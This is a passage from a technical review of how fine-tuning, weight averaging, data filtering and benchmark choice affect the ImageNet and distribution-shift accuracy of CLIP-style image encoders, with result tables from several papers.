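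The gain on ImageNet-V2 is surprising because that variant normally follows ImageNet more closely than any other. In top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses, AspectCLIP beat CyCLIP by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by 4.7 on ImageNet-V2. AspectCLIP's top-5 accuracy was also 3.7 points higher on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, even though the standard version of ImageNet-V2 is harder. One possible explanation is that the test used one of the easier versions of ImageNet-V2. Until someone repeats the test, this result is weak evidence that the new loss improves robustness.

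Yao and colleagues also report a linear probe, in which they froze the image encoder and trained a linear classifier on ImageNet's labels. AspectCLIP reached 36.8% on ImageNet, CyCLIP 36.9% and CLIP 35.5%. AspectCLIP is behind CyCLIP here but ahead on ImageNet-V2 because the ImageNet-V2 scores are zero-shot, with a classifier built from class names. On zero-shot top-5 accuracy, AspectCLIP is slightly ahead on ImageNet too.

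## Adapting a model to ImageNet

Training a pre-trained model on ImageNet's labels produces reversals more directly than any other change to the training regime. It can raise the main ImageNet score by about ten points while lowering the scores on most of the variants.

### A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors

In 2021, Radford and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the image vectors of their best CLIP model, using ImageNet's labelled training images and leaving the image encoder unchanged. This raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points over the zero-shot model, to 85.4%, a gain that had taken the field about three years. Accuracy also rose on ImageNet-V2, but it fell on the other four variants, by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. The zero-shot model therefore scores higher than the adapted one on those four and lower on ImageNet,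 although both use the same image vectors.

Even the gain on ImageNet-V2 was smaller than the ImageNet score predicts. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) reports a rise from 70.1% to 75.9%. On the logit scale, that is a gain of 0.30, compared with 0.60 on ImageNet. Between OpenAI's zero-shot ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 accuracy rise by about the same amount on that scale, so an ordinary improvement of 0.60 on ImageNet would have brought ImageNet-V2 accuracy to about 81%. Instead, the adapted model's ImageNet-V2 accuracy was about the same as that of the three models Singh and colleagues compared at a similar ImageNet accuracy.

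### From a few labelled images to all of them

Radford and colleagues also trained classifiers on 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 labelled images per class. These classifiers learn each class from images without using its name, so with very few images they do worse than the zero-shot model. With 16 images per class, the classifier matched the zero-shot model on ImageNet but was still less accurate on the shifted test sets. Effective robustness decreased as the number of images grew further, and most of it was gone with the full training set.

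The 16-image result shows that a higher ImageNet score does not itself make a model less robust, because the two classifiers have the same ImageNet accuracy and image vectors. They differ only in the source of their class vectors, which is text for one and 16,000 ImageNet photographs for the other.

### Fine-tuning the whole network

Full fine-tuning changes the image encoder as well as the classifier. Wortsman and colleagues compared it with a linear classifier on the same CLIP model, the ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels:

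| Test set | Zero-shot | Linear classifier | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5% | 75.8% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 85.3% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 58.7% | 57.9% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 76.1% | 65.4% |

Fine-tuning the whole network raised ImageNet accuracy only one point above the linear classifier's, but it lowered accuracy by another 10.7 points on ImageNet-A and 5.5 on ImageNet-R.

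The size of the loss depends on settings that barely affect the ImageNet score. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 for ten passes with two learning rates, one ten times the other, ImageNet accuracy differed by 0.3 points and accuracy on the variants differed by as much as 8 points. A team that picks its learning rate by ImageNet accuracy may well choose the one that does worse on the variants.

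### When the variant scores rise instead

Adaptation doesn't always lower the variant scores. *Interpreting CLIP* gives scores before and after full fine-tuning for models with different pre-training data, along with a linear trend for ImageNet-trained models:

logit(average over five variants) = 0.76 · logit(ImageNet) − 1.49

The last column below is the effective robustness that follows from this line.

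| Model and pre-training data | ImageNet | Average of five variants | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 75% → 85% | 72% → 67% | 38 → 21 points |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 68% → 81% | 60% → 55% | 31 → 15 points |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 67% → 80% | 56% → 56% | 28 → 17 points |
| ResNet-50, YFCC | 32% → 69% | 18% → 30% | 7 → 1 points |

The variant average falls for OpenAI's models, stays the same for LAION's and rises for the weak YFCC model, which had the most to gain from training on labelled photographs. Effective robustness falls in every row. So adaptation consistently produces off-trend differences, but causes a reversal only if the zero-shot model was already good on the variants.

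The strong models kept about half of their effective robustness, whereas Radford and colleagues found that almost all of CLIP's advantage disappeared. Part of the disagreement is probably because Radford and colleagues compared adapted CLIP with the best earlier ImageNet models, some of which had trained on far more data than ImageNet. They also averaged over a different group of test sets.

### Why the variant scores fall

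Radford and colleagues asked whether the ImageNet gain came mainly from spurious correlations, and said they had no confident answer. Three explanations are plausible, and they don't exclude one another:

- The model learns cues that hold only in ImageNet, such as the usual background of an object.
- Training distorts the pre-trained features, so that the image encoder loses some of what it learned from the web.
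- The model learns ImageNet's labelling habits, such as which object annotators name when a photograph shows two.

Distorted features can't explain the result for CLIP's linear classifier, because the image encoder didn't change. They could explain much of the extra loss from full fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues report that ImageNet-A accuracy fell by 1.6 points with the encoder fixed and by 12.3 points when it could change. On ImageNet-Sketch, though, accuracy fell by 2.2 and 3.0 points, so most of that loss occurred without changing the features.

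Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, measured how much fine-tuning changes the features of a ViT-B/16. They compared its image vectors before and after with a similarity index that equals 1 when the vectors keep the same arrangement relative to one another. After ordinary fine-tuning, the index was 0.40. They also trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each image vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and found that only 19% of the features the zero-shot model used were still in use after fine-tuning. This large change doesn't prove that the lost features caused the lower scores, because an encoder that is free to change can also learn more cues that help only on ImageNet.

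Labelling habits would explain why the gain is concentrated on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, whose makers used nearly the same labelling procedure. A classifier that has learned when annotators write "notebook" instead of "laptop" gains nothing on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R, because their makers avoided such confusable classes. But this better explains why accuracy would fail to rise on those datasets than why it would fall. Scoring both models on relabelled validation images would show how much of the 9.2-point gain comes from labelling habits, but none of these experiments included that test.

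That leaves cues specific to ImageNet as the most likely reason that accuracy falls on some test sets with a linear classifier. If most ImageNet photographs of a class show a kitchen, the classifier can give weight to the part of the image vector that encodes kitchens, which will cause errors on ObjectNet or on drawings. The evidence for this is indirect, because it comes from comparing the test sets where accuracy rose with those where it fell.

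### Averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues found a simple way to recover the lost accuracy. Their method, WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), has two steps:

1. Fine-tune the zero-shot model, with weights θ₀, on ImageNet in the usual way. Call the resulting weights θ₁.
2. Use the weights (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁, where α is a number between 0 and 1.

With α = 0.5, every weight is halfway between its old and new values. The result is a single network that costs no more to run than the original. For the same ViT-L/14 it scored:

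| Test set | Zero-shot | Averaged with the linear classifier | Averaged with the fully fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 83.7% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5% | 76.3% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 89.6% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 63.0% | 64.7% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 70.7% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 79.7% | 79.9% |

The average with the fully fine-tuned model outperforms both of the models it combines on all six test sets. On ImageNet-A, it scores 79.9%, compared with 77.7% and 65.4% for those two models.

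It is surprising that averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights works, because averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually gives a network no better than an untrained one. Here the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot weights, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the two sets of weights.

The reason is easier to see with a linear classifier, where averaging the weights amounts to averaging the two models' outputs. The models make different mistakes, and each tends to be more confident where it is more accurate. The linear classifier has the larger margin between its top two classes on ImageNet, while the zero-shot model has the larger margin under distribution shift. So when the two disagree, the averaged model matches the zero-shot model's prediction more often than the linear classifier's on every variant except ImageNet-V2.

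A model probably also learns something from ImageNet's labels that carries over to other images. If it learned only cues specific to ImageNet, mixing in the linear classifier shouldn't raise accuracy on drawings by two points. Some of that gain may come from errors cancelling out, as they often do when two models' predictions are combined, but probably not all of it.

### Tuning the prompt

Prompt tuning changes much less. CoOp, for example, keeps both encoders fixed and trains only the vectors that replace the template's words. If there are 16 vectors of 512 numbers each, and all classes share them, training adjusts about 8,000 numbers. A linear classifier for 1,000 classes on image vectors of the same length has 512,000 weights.

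The image features can't become distorted, and the text encoder must still produce every class vector from an input that includes the class name. These constraints limit how much training can exploit cues that hold only in ImageNet, though the learned vectors can still suit ImageNet's photographs better than drawings. They also limit how much the ImageNet score can rise. Wortsman and colleagues compared WiSE-FT with alternatives including CoOp, and reported that only methods that average weights matched WiSE-FT's best combinations of ImageNet and variant accuracy.

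### Methods that improve both kinds of score

Several newer methods build the restraint into the training itself. The simplest one that Morelli and colleagues tested adds a penalty to the loss:

λ · ‖r₁ − r₀‖²

Here r₀ is the image vector from the zero-shot model, r₁ is the vector from the model in training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The paper's own method, SAE-FT, instead penalises the use of dictionary features that the zero-shot model did not use for the same image. The model can therefore give more weight to a feature already in use, such as "ladder" for an image of a fire engine, without being penalised. StarFT, from 2025, targets misleading cues directly. It uses prompts that mention irrelevant features and keeps the model's predictions on them close to those of the zero-shot model.

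Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, took another approach. They blended pairs of images in varying proportions and penalised models whose outputs changed in a complicated way along the blend. The table puts their results next to those that Morelli and colleagues list, all for OpenAI's ViT-B/16:

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
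|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 61.9% | 77.7% | 50.0% | 48.3% |
| Plain fine-tuning (Zhang and colleagues) | 81.4% | 70.9% | 65.3% | 36.6% | 45.5% |
| The same with their simplicity penalty | 82.2% | 72.0% | 66.3% | 39.8% | 47.5% |
| Plain fine-tuning (Morelli and colleagues) | 81.3% | 71.7% | 71.3% | 44.5% | 49.1% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| StarFT | 82.9% | 73.8% | 77.7% | 53.7% | 52.5% |
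| Penalty on changed image vectors | 82.8% | 73.9% | 78.6% | 52.4% | 53.1% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 73.9% | 78.5% | 52.6% | 53.4% |

The two versions of plain fine-tuning have nearly the same ImageNet score, but they differ by eight points on ImageNet-A and six on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-Sketch, one scores above the zero-shot model and the other below it. Chance can't explain these differences, because Zhang and colleagues ran their version three times and the standard deviation was at most about 0.3 points on any test set. The likely cause is different training settings.

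Zhang and colleagues' penalty improved accuracy over plain fine-tuning on every test set, including ObjectNet, where it rose from 50.1% to 50.8%. But the resulting model was still less accurate than the zero-shot model on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch. It was also less accurate on ObjectNet, where *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports 54.0% for the zero-shot model. A claim that a method "improves robustness" may therefore mean only that it loses less accuracy on these test sets than plain fine-tuning does.

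The last four methods in the table match or beat the zero-shot model on every variant. All of them keep the adapted model close to the zero-shot one, which Zhang and colleagues' penalty doesn't do. How they do it seems to matter little. SAE-FT and the simple penalty never differ by more than 0.3 points, and Morelli and colleagues call their method's gain over direct regularisation marginal. StarFT, which targets misleading cues, does about as well on average as methods that treat all changes alike, so this comparison doesn't show which explanation of the losses is right.

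Weight averaging doesn't always improve both kinds of score either. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), plain fine-tuning lowered the same ViT-B/16 from its zero-shot score of 77.6% to 65.6% on ImageNet-R, and from 50.1% to 36.6% on ImageNet-A. WiSE-FT recovered most of the loss but not all of it, reaching 75.1% and 47.6%. Perhaps fine-tuning had moved the model too far for averaging to recover the rest, or a smaller α would have worked better.

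### Fine-tuning on the variants

If adaptation favours test images that resemble the new training images, the same should happen when the new training set is a variant. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, tested this with eight datasets. Five are the variants discussed here, and the other three consist of artificially altered ImageNet images. They fine-tuned a model on one dataset, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this for each dataset in turn. The table shows part of the results for a ViT-B/16 classifier trained only on ImageNet:

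| Fine-tuned on | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 79.2% | 66.4% | 15.0% | 38.0% | 28.0% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 78.4% | – | 25.2% | 41.9% | 29.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 72.9% | 60.6% | – | 36.7% | 24.9% |
| ObjectNet | 74.4% | 62.2% | 24.9% | 36.3% | 25.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 69.8% | 59.2% | 20.9% | – | 46.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 75.7% | 63.9% | 17.3% | 59.1% | – |

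Training on sketches raised ImageNet-R accuracy by 21 points and lowered ImageNet-V2 accuracy by 2.5. Training on ObjectNet's photographs raised ImageNet-A accuracy by 10 points but lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The gains between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are partly an artifact, because the two share images, so the model had trained on some of the test drawings. Even so, the pattern suggests that ImageNet's labels are not especially likely to make a model fragile, and that training on any narrow set of images tends to help most on similar images.

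Models with large-scale pre-training fared much worse. Hwang and colleagues averaged the change in accuracy over all combinations of training and test set. The ImageNet-trained model gained 1.3 points, while ViT-B/16 models pre-trained on OpenAI's data or LAION-2B and then fine-tuned on ImageNet lost about 38 points and ended up less accurate than the ImageNet-trained model. When only the linear classifier could change, the loss was 2.0 points, which is further evidence that full fine-tuning lowers accuracy mainly by changing the encoder. However, keeping the network's weights fixed doesn't always prevent a large loss. Learning a "visual prompt", a pattern added to the pixels of every image, lowered these models' accuracy by more than eight points.

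Hwang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the small size of the new training sets. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images, compared with 1.28 million in ImageNet's training set. Fine-tuning on the ImageNet validation set caused a similar collapse, so unfamiliar styles aren't the reason. When they fine-tuned a LAION-2B model on only a few ImageNet training images per class, its accuracy fell on both ImageNet and the variants, which is general forgetting rather than a disagreement between benchmarks. They don't explain why large-scale pre-training makes the collapse so severe.

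### Ranking zero-shot and adapted models

The main ImageNet score alone is not enough to rank a zero-shot model against an adapted one. The fine-tuned ViT-B/16 in Morelli and colleagues' list is 4.7 points ahead of Wortsman and colleagues' zero-shot ViT-L/14 on ImageNet and 1.2 ahead on ImageNet-V2. But it is 12 points behind on ImageNet-Sketch, 18 on ImageNet-R and 33 on ImageNet-A.

Adapting both models before comparing them removes this mismatch, but it can change which pre-training data look better. In *Interpreting CLIP*, OpenAI's zero-shot ViT-B/32 averages 50% on the variants, compared with 48% for the one trained on LAION-400M. After both are fine-tuned on ImageNet, OpenAI's model averages 45% and the LAION-400M model 48%. The comparison then partly measures how well each model keeps its performance on the variants after fine-tuning.

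### ImageNet-like images in the pre-training data

A model can also learn from ImageNet-like images before it is adapted. If its web training data contain many photographs that resemble ImageNet's, with captions that name the same classes, its ImageNet score may rise more than its scores on the variants.

*Interpreting CLIP* includes an extreme case that supports this, Fang and colleagues' ResNet-50 CLIP models trained only on captioned ImageNet images. They score 25% to 28% on ImageNet and average 9% or 10% on the variants, which puts them almost exactly on the line for ordinary ImageNet classifiers. A CLIP model of the same design trained on CC12M scores 36% on ImageNet and averages 27% on the variants. Classifying by class names therefore doesn't prevent the effects of training on ImageNet's images.

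The evidence is thinner for large web collections. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for copies of test images from 35 datasets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed a dataset's accuracy by more than 0.1 points. However, they didn't search for training images that merely resemble the test images. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added ImageNet's training images to their LAION data, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch didn't fall, but the added images made up less than 1% of the total. None of these experiments gradually increased the share of ImageNet-like images in a web-scale collection and measured the score on every variant, so the size of the effect in such collections is unknown.

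## Choosing evaluation sets for a comparison

Comparing data filters requires different test sets from comparing training recipes. A filter changes the styles and subjects in the training data, so the test sets should include drawings as well as photographs. Changes of resolution or augmentation had their largest effects on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, so a comparison of recipes should include photographs with small or oddly placed objects. For choosing a finished model for a known use, the best test is usually a labelled sample of the images the model will receive.

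The ImageNet score can be a poor guide to how well an image encoder will perform in its intended use. Many teams connect the encoder to a language model to answer questions about pictures. Bolya and colleagues tested several encoders this way with the same language model. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels averaged 69.6% on four tests with charts, documents and diagrams, while the largest encoder in Google's SigLIP 2 family averaged 56.2%, even though it is almost nine points ahead on zero-shot ImageNet.

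These rankings also depend on the rest of the system. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the nine highest-ranked combinations of encoder and language model all use SigLIP 2. Even among SigLIP 2 encoders, the best one depends on the task. With the same language model, the 384-pixel version of one encoder beat the 256-pixel version by 8.7 points on documents and 10.8 on text in images, but scored 8.0 and 6.1 points lower on two sets of captioned photographs. Their averages over all 11 tests differ by only 0.4 points.

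### How well ImageNet predicts a broader suite

Testing on ImageNet alone takes little computation, and its 50,000 images keep the sampling error small. The best evidence that it is often enough is *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco et al., 2023), a benchmark for training data. *DataComp* collected 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web and varied only the choice of training pairs, keeping the model, training code and amount of computation fixed. It tested each trained CLIP model on 38 tasks, including ImageNet, satellite pictures, tissue samples and retrieval.

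Across the models, ImageNet accuracy correlated at 0.99 with the average over the 38 tasks. Its correlation with individual tasks varied widely and was sometimes negative. Where the correlation was close to zero, the models often scored near chance, so a weak correlation may only mean that the task was too hard for all of them.

Even a correlation of 0.99 between ImageNet accuracy and the 38-task average is too weak to reliably rank filters with similar scores. If the averages have a standard deviation of 15 points, the errors in predicting them from ImageNet accuracy have a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − 0.99²), or 2.1 points, and the leading filters usually differ by less than that.

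Gadre and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 models on selections from 128 million image-caption pairs, and the table shows the best filter on each of five measures. The "CLIP score" is the similarity between an image and its caption, as computed by one of OpenAI's models. "ImageNet-like" filters group the images by content and keep the groups closest to ImageNet's training images. VTAB is a collection of varied classification tasks. The best score in each column is in bold.

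| Filter | ImageNet | Six variants | VTAB | Retrieval | 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-like (1,000 classes) and top 30% by CLIP score | **30.5** | 24.3 | 34.2 | 25.0 | 32.8 |
| ImageNet-like (21,000 classes) and top 30% by CLIP score | 29.8 | **24.4** | 34.7 | 25.6 | 33.6 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 28.5 | 24.0 | **35.5** | 25.3 | 33.8 |
| Top 50% by CLIP score (larger scoring model) | 25.4 | 21.8 | 32.2 | **26.2** | 31.5 |
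| Top 30% by CLIP score, without the top 5% | 28.1 | 23.0 | 35.2 | 25.4 | **33.9** |

A different filter wins on each measure, but two of the winners lead by only 0.1 points, which is no evidence of a real difference. The retrieval result is more informative. Someone who used ImageNet scores to choose a filter for retrieval would pick the one in the first row, which is 5.1 points better than the fourth-row filter on ImageNet but 1.2 points worse at retrieval.

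The choice of measure mattered less with more data. When the pool held all 12.8 billion pairs, a filter of the first type scored highest on ImageNet, the variants, VTAB and the 38-task average. A filter like the one used for LAION-2B was better only at retrieval, by 1.2 points. But Gadre and colleagues compared far fewer filters at that size, because each training run took 81 hours on 512 GPUs.

### When the filter was built from ImageNet

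ImageNet is a less neutral test when its images are used to filter the training data. With a pool of 1.28 billion pairs, training on images selected for their similarity to ImageNet's gave 57.2% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 45.4% on the six variants. Training on pairs whose captions contained ImageNet class names gave 56.1% and 46.5%. The ranking of the two filters also reversed between ImageNet and the variants with the smaller pool, though the gap on the variants was only 0.2 points. The filters also used different class lists, so filtering by image instead of text may not be the only cause.

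Another pair of filters gives clearer evidence. One kept the 40% of images closest to ImageNet's, and the other kept the 75% of image-text pairs with the highest CLIP scores. The models trained on the two filtered sets both scored 21.2% on ImageNet, but the first averaged 15.9% on the variants and the second averaged 18.0%. Although these are weak models from single runs, the result is what one would expect if training images that resemble ImageNet's raise the ImageNet score more than the variant scores.

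ImageNet is a reasonable way to discard clearly bad candidates, especially when none of them used ImageNet for selection. A broader suite is more useful for comparing the few that remain. Small training runs can also help discard bad candidates. Gadre and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between results at different scales, which is high enough to drop poor filters early but too low to identify the best one reliably.

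### Models with the same ImageNet accuracy

Some differences that matter in use don't appear in any accuracy score. In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024) compared four models of similar size. Two, a vision transformer and a convolutional ConvNeXt, were trained on ImageNet's labels and each scored 85.5% on ImageNet. The other two were CLIP models with the same architectures, trained on LAION-400M, and scored 67.0% and 66.3% zero-shot.

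Within each pair, the models behaved differently despite nearly equal scores. When an image combined the shape of one class with the surface texture of another, the transformers chose the shape more often than the ConvNeXts did. The ConvNeXts did better on computer-generated images.

The two CLIP models were also overconfident, meaning they were right less often than their confidence scores implied, even on ImageNet-R, where they were more accurate than the supervised models. Overconfidence matters to anyone who plans to accept a model's confident answers and send the rest to a person. An earlier study reached a different conclusion about CLIP's confidence. Vishniakov and colleagues attribute the difference to that study's use of OpenAI's models instead of LAION-trained ones.

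Comparisons between the CLIP and supervised models are harder to interpret because of the 18-point gap on ImageNet. For images with some unusual property, such as poor light, Vishniakov and colleagues report an error ratio:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on images with the property) / (1 − accuracy on all images)

CLIP's lower error ratios have been described as fewer mistakes relative to its ImageNet accuracy. But a less accurate model can easily have a lower ratio, because the ratio divides a model's error rate on one type of image by its error rate on all images. Suppose CLIP is right on 67% of all images and 55% of dark ones, and a supervised model is right on 85.5% and 78%. The ratios are 45/33 = 1.36 for CLIP and 22/14.5 = 1.52 for the supervised model, even though the supervised model classifies far more of the dark images correctly.

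The supervised models had higher raw accuracy than the CLIP models on most of the ImageNet variants, including ImageNet-A. The CLIP models led only on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Vishniakov and colleagues think the supervised models benefited because the variants share ImageNet's classes, and they call for robustness tests unrelated to ImageNet. When they trained linear classifiers on 19 other datasets, the CLIP models did better than the supervised transformer, and the supervised ConvNeXt came close to the CLIP models.

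### Whether robustness carries over to other tasks

Robustness measured on ImageNet may not persist when a network is adapted to another task. Yamada and Otani (2022) tested this in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, using the blur, noise and similar effects of ImageNet-C. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50, two ResNet-50s trained to resist such effects, and a small Swin transformer without that training. They then used each network to locate objects, label every pixel of a scene, and classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10.

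When the networks' weights stayed fixed, much of the robustness carried over. Noise lowered the object-detection score by 36% for the ordinary ResNet-50, but by only 16% for the network trained with DeepAugment and a second augmentation method. The usual practice, however, is to fine-tune all the weights. After full fine-tuning, the Swin transformer lost the least on detection and pixel labelling, and the ordinary ResNet-50 lost the least on CIFAR-10, although the DeepAugment network had been the most robust on ImageNet-C.

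Yamada and Otani studied supervised models and artificially corrupted images, so their results may not hold for CLIP or for natural variants. The results are still a reason to test a model after adapting it the way it will be adapted in practice.

### What an average rewards

In an equal-weight average, test sets on which scores vary widely influence the ranking more than those on which scores barely differ. In the *Perception Encoder* comparison of training recipes, for example, ImageNet-A accounted for 43% of the rise in the six-set average. Converting accuracies to logits before averaging lowers ImageNet-A's share only to 38%, while raising ImageNet-R's from 8% to 19%. The average also includes ImageNet itself, so it partly repeats the score it is meant to supplement.

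This can determine which model comes first. Bolya and colleagues compare their finished Perception Encoder (PE) models with SigLIP 2 at three sizes. The last two columns remove ImageNet-A from the same average:

| Size | SigLIP 2, six sets | PE, six sets | SigLIP 2, without ImageNet-A | PE, without ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 73.1% | 73.2% | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| Large | 83.3% | 83.9% | 83.2% | 82.9% |
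| Largest | 86.2% | 86.6% | 85.4% | 85.4% |

PE leads at every size on the full average. Without ImageNet-A, it trails at two sizes and ties at the third.

For the base models, we can calculate the weight at which the order changes. PE is 7.4 points ahead on ImageNet-A and 1.4 points behind on the average of the other five sets. If ImageNet-A has weight w and the other five share the rest equally, PE's lead is

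7.4w − 1.4(1 − w)

This is zero when w = 1.4/8.8, or 15.9%. An equal average of six sets gives ImageNet-A a weight of 16.7%, just enough to put PE ahead. Nothing about how these models are likely to be used favours 16.7% over 15%, so the average gives no good reason to prefer either model.

A team that needs a single number should weight the test sets according to the intended use, before seeing any scores. It should also publish the score on each test set and check whether leaving out any one of them changes the ranking.

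### Counting overlapping test sets

Results on six test sets also provide less evidence than six independent results would. Accuracy on ImageNet-V2 follows accuracy on ImageNet so closely that a gain on both is barely more evidence than a gain on one, and ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch share many drawings.

A standard formula shows how much overlap can cost. If the differences between two models on k test sets all have the same variance, and each pair of differences has correlation r, their average is as precise as the average of

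k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent results. With six sets and a correlation of 0.5, that is 6/3.5, or about 1.7. The real correlations depend on which regimes a team compares, so this is only an illustration.

To avoid double counting, a comparison can group ImageNet with ImageNet-V2 as evidence about ordinary photographs, and ImageNet-R with ImageNet-Sketch as evidence about style. ObjectNet and ImageNet-A should probably stay separate because augmentation helped far more on ObjectNet than on ImageNet-A in the recipe comparison, even though both contain many small, central objects.

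### Test sets near their ceiling

Some of these test sets can no longer separate the strongest models. The table compares CoCa, a Google model from 2022, with the largest SigLIP 2 and PE models from 2025, using scores that Bolya and colleagues list:

| Test set | CoCa | SigLIP 2 | PE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.3% | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 80.7% | 79.8% | 80.2% |
| ObjectNet | 82.7% | 88.0% | 88.2% |
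| ImageNet-A | 90.2% | 90.5% | 92.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 96.5% | 96.6% | 96.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 77.6% | 77.4% | 76.5% |

Scores on ImageNet-R are the closest to 100%, and the three models are within 0.1 points of one another. Scores on ImageNet-A have passed 90%, its creators' estimate of human accuracy. ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch seem to leave more room for improvement, but the newer models do no better on them than CoCa. Part of the reason may be that these three sets use all 1,000 classes, including those that overlap or that even a careful person could not tell apart. The distance from 100% is therefore a poor measure of how much improvement is still possible.

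The same sets remain useful for smaller models. The base version of SigLIP 2 scores 91.7% on ImageNet-R and 55.0% on ImageNet-A, while the base version of PE scores 88.7% and 62.4%.

Harder tests can also be closer to a real use. Bolya and colleagues tested the base models on iNaturalist 2017, which requires naming species of plants and animals, and on Dollar Street, which contains photos of household objects in homes around the world. PE led by 9.0 points on iNaturalist (25.9% to 16.9%) and trailed by 3.8 on Dollar Street (52.1% to 55.9%). The two models' ImageNet scores differ by 0.2 points, which is too little to help anyone choose between them for either purpose.

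### LAION-C

Two newer test sets are meant to measure things that the older variants mix together or no longer test. LAION-C uses artificial distortions designed to be rare on the web, so it tests whether a model can handle distortions that it probably never saw in training. These include mosaics, shifted image segments, bent vertical lines, overlaid shapes, pasted stickers and a checkerboard of light and dark squares.

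In *LAION-C*, Li and colleagues grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, so confusing two dog breeds doesn't count as a mistake. They also removed ambiguous images by hand and tested 19 people in a laboratory. Most of the older variants have no such laboratory data. The best models roughly matched the best person on three of the six distortions and did much better on the other three.

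The test has over 130,000 images, but they all come from 4,368 photographs, each distorted in 30 ways. Many of the models had also been fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels, so their ranking may not hold for zero-shot models.

### COVAR

COVAR varies one property of an image at a time. *Concept Regions Matter* introduced it in response to CounterAnimal, whose easy and hard photographs differ in more than their backgrounds. The researchers took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 backgrounds. They then changed its size, viewpoint, position or orientation, for a total of 396,000 images.

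New backgrounds alone lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 by about 24 points, with drops ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Across the 18 models tested, making the object smaller or changing the viewpoint caused the largest further drops.

The team also estimated why each error occurred by hiding parts of the image to find which region most affected the model's answer, then checking whether that region belonged to the object or the background. Two models trained on DataComp-1B, a ViT-B/32 and a ViT-B/16, had almost the same accuracy with new backgrounds (55.8% and 55.7%), but the background accounted for 23.6% of the ViT-B/32's errors and only 14.2% of the ViT-B/16's.

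COVAR also gives mixed evidence on whether higher resolution helps mainly with small objects. Going from 224 to 336 pixels raised the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 by 3.5 points on the images with resized objects and 1.1 points on the images with only new backgrounds. But for a ViT-H/14 trained on another dataset, going from 224 to 378 pixels raised accuracy by only 1.1 points on the images with resized objects and 2.0 points on those with only new backgrounds.

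All of COVAR's images derive from 1,650 photographs, and the editing model may have introduced flaws that make some objects harder to recognise. COVAR is therefore better suited to finding out why a model fails than to estimating how often it will fail in use.

### Tuning on the variants

A variant stops being a fair test once a team uses it to make choices. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good recipes, and chance makes their scores on a variant differ with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest-scoring recipe will look about 0.9 points better than a typical one.

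Training on similarly distorted images has a much larger effect. To check that the LAION-C images were still recognisable, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large model on other ImageNet photographs with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on images cut into vertical lines, and from 24.6% to 67.4% on images covered with stickers. They ask others not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, because a high score would no longer show that a model can classify images with unfamiliar distortions.

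Choosing the test set after seeing the results is just as misleading. If two regimes are equally good and five variants give independent results, the new regime has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of leading on at least one variant. A paper that reports only that variant can nearly always show an improvement.

The safest test set is one that nobody has used to make decisions. Gadre and colleagues kept three test sets secret for a year for this reason. They also removed near copies of the test images from their pool, about 3% of its images. A smaller team can set aside one variant, or a sample of its own images, and use it once at the end.

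### Two regimes that disagree

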